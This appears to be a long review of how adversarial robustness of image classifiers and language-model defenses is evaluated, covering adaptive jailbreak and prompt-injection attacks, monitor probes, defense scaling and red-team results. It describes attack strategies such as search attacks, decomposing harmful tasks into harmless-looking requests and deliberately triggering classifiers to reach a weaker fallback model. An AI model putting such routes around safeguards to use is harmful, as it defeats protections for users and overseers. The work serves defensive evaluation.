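Attackers can also rehearse against the monitoring itself. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that judging similar queries as a group cut the success rates of two automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. However, attacks adapted to this defense, partly by rehearsing on stand-ins, succeeded up to 100% of the time.

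## How strong must the tested attacks be?

A tester who ran only the two original attacks on the clustering defense would have published a badly wrong frontier. A measured frontier includes only the attacks someone tried, so apart from errors by the judge, it can overstate a defense's robustness but not understate it. If attackers do worse against defense B than defense A, B may be better, or people may have tried less hard to break it.

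Showing that a defense is strong requires a mathematical proof that no attack of a given kind can work. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they exist. But in 2019, proofs covered only small changes to particular pictures, and the best defenses without proofs seemed to resist far larger changes.

### Three studies of image defenses

Strong attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses, accepted at the major machine learning conference ICLR, that supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied mainly on making the gradient useless, by adding a step that has no gradient, adding randomness, or running such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

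The researchers found ways around all three obstacles. They used a smooth approximation of the troublesome step when computing the gradient, averaged the gradient over many random choices, or reformulated the problem to avoid the long computation. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with training on attacked pictures and measured 80% accuracy under their own attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding made the classifier less robust.

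The designers' own results showed that their full-access attack was a poor one. It had reduced accuracy only to 80%, while attack pictures made on a different model had reduced it to 67%, and full access can't make an attacker weaker. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a weak attack, such as random guessing that finds mistakes the gradient attack missed. They define an adaptive attack strictly: the attacker designs it after the defense is complete, uses knowledge of the defense, and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers later change the defense, they need a new adaptive attack.

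A year later, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testers. One item is to plot attack success against the attacker's budget, which for images is how much the attacker may change the picture. The plot should continue until success reaches 100%, because an unlimited change can turn any picture into a different one. If the curve levels off below 100%, something is wrong with the attack. Another item is to double the number of attack steps and check that success doesn't rise.

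The checklist also recommends counting a picture as broken if any of the tested attacks breaks it. If the budget limits the change to the picture, trying five attacks separately doesn't use more of it than trying one. If the budget limits calls to the target, five attacks can use five times as many calls as one, so the combined result has to be plotted at the total number of calls.

By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all thirteen defenses they examined. The defenses' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. Others had optimized a quantity that didn't correspond to a successful attack, so even a perfect search could have failed.

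Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on the thirteen defenses were simpler than the ones the defenses' designers had tried and used only well-known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need adjusting to the defense. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the results can't be used to estimate how many published defenses fail.

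### Twelve defenses for language models

Research on language models largely returned to testing with fixed lists of old attacks, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. The researchers attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing from four families of attack for each:

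- gradient attacks, which use the model's gradients to pick tokens;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model by rewarding progress;
- search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts;
- human attackers, over 500 of whom joined an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

"The Attacker Moves Second" assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it doesn't count a defense as secure if it only makes attacks modestly more expensive. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the twelve defenses tested. They succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, a filter, and against Data Sentinel they made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy. The original papers for most of the twelve defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

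Three of the defenses rely only on prompting. RPO targets jailbreaks, and the reinforcement-learning attack beat it 98% of the time. The other two target prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against AI agents, the fixed attack succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time, and the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

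These two figures don't hold for every model, as some of the detailed results show:

| Defense | Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| None | MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 37 |
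| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The 1% is for MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting hardly helps even against the fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never works with or without spotlighting, so we can't tell from it whether spotlighting does anything.

Spotlighting seems to help GPT-5 Mini against the search attack, whose success rate falls from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. Part of the fall could be chance, because they used 80 test cases and saw large differences between runs of the search.

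The median query counts leave out every case in which the search did not succeed within its limit of 800 queries. With spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the median over successful cases is 73.5 queries, but the search failed in more than half the cases, so the median over all cases is above 800.

The researchers also compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of defense and model. The search broke 69% of them, and the people together broke all of them. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search had only one run. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

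The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so it had run long enough by the doubling test in the 2019 checklist. People still broke the combinations that the search couldn't break. A flat curve shows that one method has stopped finding new attacks, but another method may still find some.

The study left out one important type of defense, in which the agent chooses its actions before reading any untrusted material. The attacks would have been bound to fail against this defense in most of the chosen cases. Nasr and colleagues point out that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Still, the study's results can't be extended to every defense against prompt injection.

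### Attackers that learn from failure

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark paper presented at the ICML conference, measures how much attackers gain by adapting. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting a paper-reviewing assistant to accept a particular submission. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies. The defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

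In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so a longer test would probably have found more successes.

Fifteen attempts might do better than one by luck alone. To check this, the researchers ran three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker, each with 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers that couldn't see them won none. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Formulas that treat attempts as independent leave out this learning from earlier attempts.

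An adaptive attack becomes a static one if a tester saves it and reuses it on another model. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had beaten, but in only 12% on the other two. A developer who tested a new model with this collection would see a low success rate even if the model were no more robust than the old ones.

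The choice of attacker matters too. Opus was the strongest overall, with 53 wins in 315 contests, and GPT-5.4 was the weakest, with 17. But in a game scenario where the attacker tries to get free goods from a merchant, Opus won none of its 15 contests, while GPT-5.4 won all five of its contests against Gemini. A tester who used only Opus would have recorded Gemini as safe in this scenario.

Jain and colleagues argue more broadly for using several attackers. They report that three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But the three also had three times as many contests, which weakens this evidence. Against Opus, the best attacker found 15 such inputs in 105 contests, and all three found 25 in 315. At the same rate, the best attacker would have found about 45 in 315.

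### Six thousand emails

In February 2026, a programmer invited the public to try to extract secrets from an AI email assistant by sending it emails. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had access to a file of secrets, and had about 15 lines of instructions telling it not to reveal them (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). Of about 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people, none succeeded (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*).

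If the 6,000 attempts were independent, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.05% per attempt, or 1 in 2,000. An attacker with that success rate would have an even chance of getting the secrets within about 1,400 emails. But attempts by the same person are likely to resemble each other, so they may not be independent. Counting people instead of emails gives an upper limit of about 0.15% per person.

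Both limits apply only to attackers like the ones who took part. Most of them made one-shot attempts, and the assistant didn't reply to every email because replies cost money. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous. Because it received so many attacks, the assistant also began to skip emails that looked like further attempts, and noted that the volume suggested a security exercise. An assistant reading an ordinary inbox would be an easier target for a skilled attacker.

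The same model did much worse against the adaptive attackers in the ICML benchmark. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 is a coding assistant whose context includes a previous user's password, and attackers extracted the password in 30 of 60 contests. The task and instructions were also different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone. It does show that the email result can't be applied to other attackers and settings.

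The average success rate across many attackers can be close to zero even when one of them succeeds. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which the success rate per submission was 0.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro with a defense called MELON, yet they report that participants beat every challenge. A rate that rounds to 0.0% can be almost 1 in 2,000, about the same as the upper limit from the emails.

Willison reasonably takes the email result as a sign that training by AI developers has made prompt injection much harder. He still advises against using such an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

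### Why text is harder to test than images

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative models make adaptive testing harder. An attack on an image classifier has a clearly defined goal, which is to produce a wrong label, and a clear limit on how much the picture may change. An attack on a language model has a vaguer goal, such as getting a harmful answer, and can use any text. Gradients are also less useful, because text consists of separate tokens and can't change by tiny amounts as a pixel can. Automated attacks on images reliably beat human ones, but the strongest attacks on language models still came from people when the paper appeared.

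An attack on an image model must reach 100% success once it is allowed to change the image enough, so if its success rate levels off at 60%, the attack is faulty. Against a language model, the same result could mean a faulty attack or a good defense, because no number of queries guarantees success. Testers therefore lose one of the best checks on their work. They can partly replace it by running the same attack on the model without its defense. If the attack fails there too, as the fixed attack did on GPT-5 Mini, its failure against the defense is not evidence of robustness.

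The judge is another weak point. Rando and colleagues note that an attack that fools the model may also fool the judge into marking a harmful reply as harmless. In the extreme case, a defense that blocked every reply the judge would mark as harmful would get a perfect score, however many harmful replies the judge missed.

Strong automated attacks can also make a defense look weaker than it is by exploiting the judge. This is the main exception to the rule that a measured frontier makes the defense look stronger than it is. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker was supposed to make the model produce a particular phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own input, which raised its score without exposing a real weakness in the defense. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

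Companies often update closed models without announcing it. A tester who repeats an experiment months later may get a different result without knowing whether the attack or the model caused the difference. A frontier measured on a closed model therefore needs a test date and, if possible, the model's version number.

### Reporting the effort behind an attack

To judge how close a measured frontier might be to the real one, readers need to know how hard the testers tried. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to report all of an attack's settings and how they chose them, partly because this shows how far the testers adapted the attack to the defense. Tramèr and colleagues add that papers usually describe only the attack that finally worked, so readers don't learn how the researchers found it or what else they tried.

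For a frontier, the most useful details are:

- what the attackers knew about the defense, and whether they designed their attacks after it was complete;
- which methods and settings they tried, including those that failed;
- how many hours, queries and dollars they spent on development;
- how well the same attacks did without the defense;
- whether success was still rising when the testing stopped.

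Evaluations should report the resources needed to develop an attack separately from those needed to run it, because development adds less per goal the more often the attacker reuses the attack. Suppose an attack takes 20,000 queries to develop and then 5 per goal. Three attackers using it would be at different points on the frontier: one with a single goal needs 20,005 queries, one with 100 goals needs an average of 205 per goal, and one who copies the finished attack needs 5 per goal.

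Unequal effort can also reverse a comparison between defenses. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and flags a possible attack if the agent repeats any of its actions. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defense worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. On the same model, the search attack succeeded 82% of the time against Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google. MELON therefore looks better than Model Armor only when its attacker doesn't know how it works.

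## How much does extra spending on defense raise the cost of attack?

A developer deciding whether to spend more on defense needs to know how much the spending would raise an attacker's costs. The risk-compute curves in *Risk Under Pressure* don't show this because only the attacker's computation varies in them. To measure it, a tester has to vary the defender's computation too.

Suppose a defense takes D units of computation to build, and an attacker then needs A units to reach some fixed success rate. If the results form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, then:

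A = c × D^s

The exponent s is the slope of the line, and doubling the spending on defense, D, multiplies the attacker's cost, A, by 2^s. If the slope is 1, the attacker's cost doubles. If the slope is 0.5, it rises by only 41%, and the defender has to spend four times as much to double it.

Attacking can cost more than defending even when the slope is below 1, because the comparison also depends on c. If an attack initially costs 100 times as much as the defense and the slope is 0.5, the attack remains more expensive until the defender has multiplied spending by 10,000.

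### Adversarial training on small classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, first posted in 2024, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured lines of this kind for *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the model, adds the attacked inputs to its training data with the correct answers, and trains it further.

The researchers used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most tasks were classification with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam, a movie review is positive or two passwords match. The attacks, GCG, BEAST and RandomToken, add a short string of tokens to the input. BEAST builds the string one token at a time, and RandomToken picks tokens at random. An attack succeeds if the model classifies the original input correctly but the altered one incorrectly.

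Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 more examples and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

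In one result for Pythia on spam, an attack on a single email succeeded 50% of the time using a millionth of the model's pretraining computation. Adversarial training reduced that success rate to less than 10%, using a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, or as much as attacking ten emails. An attacker who would accept any misclassified email then had to attack more than ten emails on average to get one, up from two.

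### The measured slopes and the extrapolation

For each model size, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation GCG needs per input to reach a 2% success rate, and plotted this against the computation used for adversarial training. The slope was below 1 for every size, so if attacker and defender both double their computation, the attack success rate rises. The paper plots the slopes without giving their values, so it shows that the attacker gains when both sides double their computation, but not by how much.

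The defender's axis shows computation done once to protect every input, while the attacker's axis shows the computation used to attack one input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs about 50 inputs on average to get one success, so the computation per success is about 50 times the plotted figure. This moves the line up without changing its slope.

As models grow, the lines move up and to the left, so attacks require more computation relative to defense. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. That is an extrapolation, since the attacker gained at every size they tested when both sides doubled their computation. A defender would also have to keep moving to larger models to benefit from the trend, and the plot's defense computation doesn't include building and running those models.

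### What a larger model costs to defend

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) gives numbers for the defender's side. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the method and decision rules before looking at the outcomes. It reanalyzes data that Howe and colleagues released, so it doesn't independently confirm their results.

Canale calculated how much adversarial training each of eight Pythia models (7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters) needed before a 128-step GCG attack succeeded on at most 10% of inputs. Each model also had to stay within two percentage points of its original accuracy on ordinary inputs.

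On the spam task, the number of training examples needed fell as model size to the power −0.42, with a 95% interval of −0.52 to −0.31. A model ten times as large therefore needed about 62% fewer examples. But each example takes about ten times as much computation on the larger model, so the total still rose about fourfold. The other tasks gave smaller increases:

| Task | Exponent for total defense computation (95% interval) | Increase for a model ten times as large |
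|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times |
| Word length | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 times |
| Movie reviews | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 times |

Pretraining computation grows in proportion to the size of these models, so the defense used a smaller share of it for larger models. On spam, that share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

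Canale didn't measure the attacker's computation, but 128 steps of GCG take ten times as much computation on a model ten times as large. The defender needs 4 times as much computation to keep GCG at a 10% success rate on spam, while the attacker needs 10 times as much. This difference alone would move the lines in the direction Howe and colleagues observed, even though the attacker takes the same number of steps.

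The exponents are also uncertain because the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest models had up to 60 rounds and the largest as few as 5, which Canale thinks probably makes the exponent too low. The four smallest models were all trained the same way, but the exponent estimated from them is 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to confirm or rule out this bias.

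Adversarial training does much less against attacks that it didn't include. Models trained against RandomToken instead of GCG didn't reach the 10% target against GCG at any level of spending tested, and GCG's lowest success rates against them were between 15% and 35%. The position of the added text also matters. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of the input, and the larger models resisted strings placed 90% of the way through almost as well, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

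Measurements made with one attack can overstate how much extra spending on defense raises the cost of attack. Once the attacker has a cheaper attack that the defender's training doesn't cover, more of the same training adds little to the attacker's cost.

### From small classifiers to deployed systems

One advantage of studying classification is that a wrong label is easy to recognize, so the results don't depend on an unreliable judge. The robustness of classifiers also matters in its own right, because some deployed defenses are classifiers, including the filters that screen requests and replies.

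The results are much less informative about chatbots and agents. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were better at resisting GCG attacks meant to make them answer harmful requests, but didn't measure how adversarial training changed the resources those attacks required. Users of a closed model also can't run GCG on it directly.

Deployed systems usually combine several defenses, and each could have its own slope. Howe and colleagues point out that newer methods of adversarial training find attacked examples with less computation, which could improve the slope for the defender. A plot that measures only computation also leaves out account bans. The slopes below 1 are good evidence about one form of adversarial training on small models, but they aren't enough to predict what an extra million dollars would achieve for a current commercial system.

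### Reasoning time as a defense

A developer can also defend a model by using more computation when it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can let them reason for longer. Adversarial training uses extra computation once, but longer reasoning uses it on every query, including those from ordinary users. A developer can, however, reserve longer reasoning for situations where a mistake would be serious.

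In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They plotted the attack success rate with the model's reasoning computation on one axis and the attacker's resources on the other. They measured those resources as computation in some experiments, and in others as the length of the attack prompt, the number of queries or the number of instructions hidden in a web page, so the results don't give a single slope relating the two.

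In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker could write almost anything there, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. With the attacker's resources fixed, the attacker's success rate generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in web pages. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

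Human attackers also needed more attempts when o1-preview reasoned more. Forty people attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average covers only 20 successful prompts. If attempts were independent, the difference between the lowest and highest levels would be about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

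Longer reasoning didn't always help. When an automated attacker rewrote harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which counted an attack as successful even though the attacker had often removed the harmful intent and the model had given information that its policy allowed. In some arithmetic tests, attacks became more successful when the model first began to reason a little longer, apparently because it needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

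Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview mostly resisted. A developer could detect this attack by looking for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, possibly because the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

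Image attacks were harder to defend against. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that, with pictures altered to fool another company's model, the largest amount of reasoning shown reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. They propose that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model fairly robust, since a model that misreads the altered picture can't apply its instructions to it.

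Researchers told three image-reading models to ignore text in a picture, then measured how low a probability each model assigned to the attacker's desired reply. The instruction made the attack considerably harder on the model with the most adversarial training, made little difference on the one with a moderate amount, and didn't protect the one with none. If this pattern holds generally, extra training and extra reasoning can't be judged separately, because each affects how much the other helps.

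*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in open models. Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning limit 160-fold, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, reduced the success rate of injected instructions from about 65% to 25%. These were simple attacks that didn't adapt to the model, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests.

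Longer reasoning can even help the attacker if the reasoning is visible. If each token might reveal something harmful or secret, a leak becomes more likely as the number of tokens grows. Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of this, one model avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases when its reasoning limit was 100 tokens, but in about 87% when the limit was 8,000.

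A model may also have a lower attack success rate because it refuses more requests of every kind. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open models with reasoning turned on and off, using both harmful and harmless requests. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome with or without reasoning. When they reasoned, three of the models tended to comply more often with both kinds of request, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse more of both. None became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and forcing the models to reason for longer didn't change this.

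Ri and colleagues could usually predict from a model's internal state, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would refuse. This may explain why extra reasoning does so little against harmful requests. The finding is consistent with the gains against prompt injection, where the model has an explicit rule about which text to ignore and can use the extra reasoning to apply it.

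## What do AI developers and government testers report?

Academic researchers usually test open models or a single defense. Developers and government institutes can test commercial systems with their filters and monitors in place, but their published results cover only parts of the trade-off between success, cost, queries and detection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported how long its experts need to break a system, and Anthropic reports how attack success grows with the number of attempts.

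### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the system comply with a high share of requests for help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the comparison measures effort at a roughly fixed level of success.

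Two systems are too few to establish a trend. Part of the difference also arose because the expert broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second. AISI believes a novice starting from nothing would take far longer than 7 hours.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given them all the same result, but the time needed varied widely. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. A system that took hours to jailbreak for biological misuse could be much easier to break on other topics, and models with published weights were quick to break. AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI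 also warns that a compliant answer may be wrong, or useless to a novice.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a more recent test in which Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, tried to get the model's help reproducing known software exploits. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, so the test gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. This result can't be compared with AISI's 7 hours, because the testers, the type of harm and the tasks were all different.

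Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic rejected all of them. In ten, the testers had split a task into harmless-looking requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well alone. Running the weaker model without Fable 5.1's help would test this. The test matters because a working exploit is just as useful to an attacker whichever model wrote each part.

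A similar disagreement followed a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, the previous version. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. In both cases the model's developer was the judge. A verdict either way would be more convincing if it came from an independent judge applying a criterion published in advance.

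Two other outside tests of Fable 5.1 also found little. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts on cybersecurity and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security company, tried 200 questions in chat, half harmful and half with both good and bad uses. It got useful information on two, both from the second group.

### Prompt injection after one, ten and fifteen attempts

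Anthropic reported that prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. (Press accounts disagree about which test produced these figures.) If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, so here too the measured rate rose more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

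Anthropic tests newer models with a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several developers, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against AI agents. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from these competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. They cover 37 scenarios, such as stealing private data or making an unintended payment.

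| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, and tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The comparison leaves out models that had been targets in the competitions, because many of the attacks were tailored to them.

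The average also hides differences between kinds of work. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 had succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% of the time when it was coding, and never when it used other software tools.

These rates are comparable only within one version of the benchmark. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported attack success rates of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. After adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, it reported 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model. On this expanded test, Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 1.0%, almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing that 1.0% with Opus 5's original 2.0% would suggest that the rate had only halved.

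### Two hundred attempts by a trained attacker

The benchmark is a fixed list of attacks, so it provides little evidence about attackers who tailor their attacks to the target. To test against such attackers, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. In coding, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeed, which is roughly ASR@1, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which gives ASR@200. It measures both with and without *probes*, monitors that check outside material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

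In September 2026, Anthropic published results for two versions of Shade. Gray Swan had trained the newer one for longer and on more varied attacks. All the models in this table used extended reasoning:

| Shade version and model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, probes on | Scenarios, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
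| Older, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Older, Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Newer, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Newer, Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Newer, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut the newer Shade's success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but Shade still broke 36 of the 38 scenarios it had broken without them. The probes are therefore a strong defense against an attacker who gets one attempt, but a very weak one against an attacker who gets 200. A developer deciding whether to use them needs both measures.

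The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of two models. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 per attempt against the older Shade, but clearly less robust against the newer one. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, with no extra safeguards in place. That was a different model, but the newer Shade's results suggest that a score of zero like this one can depend heavily on the attacker.

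Small differences in these tables may be due to chance. With reasoning off, the older Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 in four scenarios without probes and in seven with them, although a monitor that only blocks attacks shouldn't help the attacker.

### Which model answers the request?

Fable 5.1's figures include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8. Most Anthropic products pass a request to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5.1's safety classifiers flag it as possibly dangerous, for example because it looks like hacking. About 64% of the newer Shade's requests went to Opus 4.8. The reported figures imply that Shade succeeded on nearly 90% of these, and it succeeded on none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

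Fable 5.1 may well be much harder to attack, but this comparison can't show how much harder, because the classifiers determined which requests each model received. A data leak harms the user just as much when it comes from the older model, so the combined 56.87% is the relevant figure for the product without probes. An attacker might also trigger the classifiers on purpose to reach the weaker model.

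This weakness did not show up on the fixed benchmark, where attacks succeeded on 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic concluded that passing requests to the older model did no harm on that test.

The switch between models also makes published figures hard to compare over time. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5's system card listed success rates for adaptive attacks in coding of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Three months later, Anthropic reported 9.70% for Fable 5 against the older Shade without probes. Opus 4.8 handled 99% of the requests in the later test, but 9.70% is also well above its earlier rate, so something else about the test must have changed too. Anthropic has also corrected earlier system cards that labeled some runs "without thinking" when they had used reasoning.

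Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November, so all these results describe the previous release.

### Screens and browsers

Agents that operate a computer through its screen used to be much easier to attack. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the overall rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The two rates for 200 attempts match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later test of the same kind used 14 scenarios. If this test also used 14, the safeguards' apparent benefit of 21 percentage points comes from three scenarios.

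In the September test, Shade's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, once in each of two scenarios out of 14. Its attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better than Opus 5 on successful attempts but worse on scenarios. Anthropic reasonably treats the difference in attempts as noise, and a difference of one scenario is no stronger evidence.

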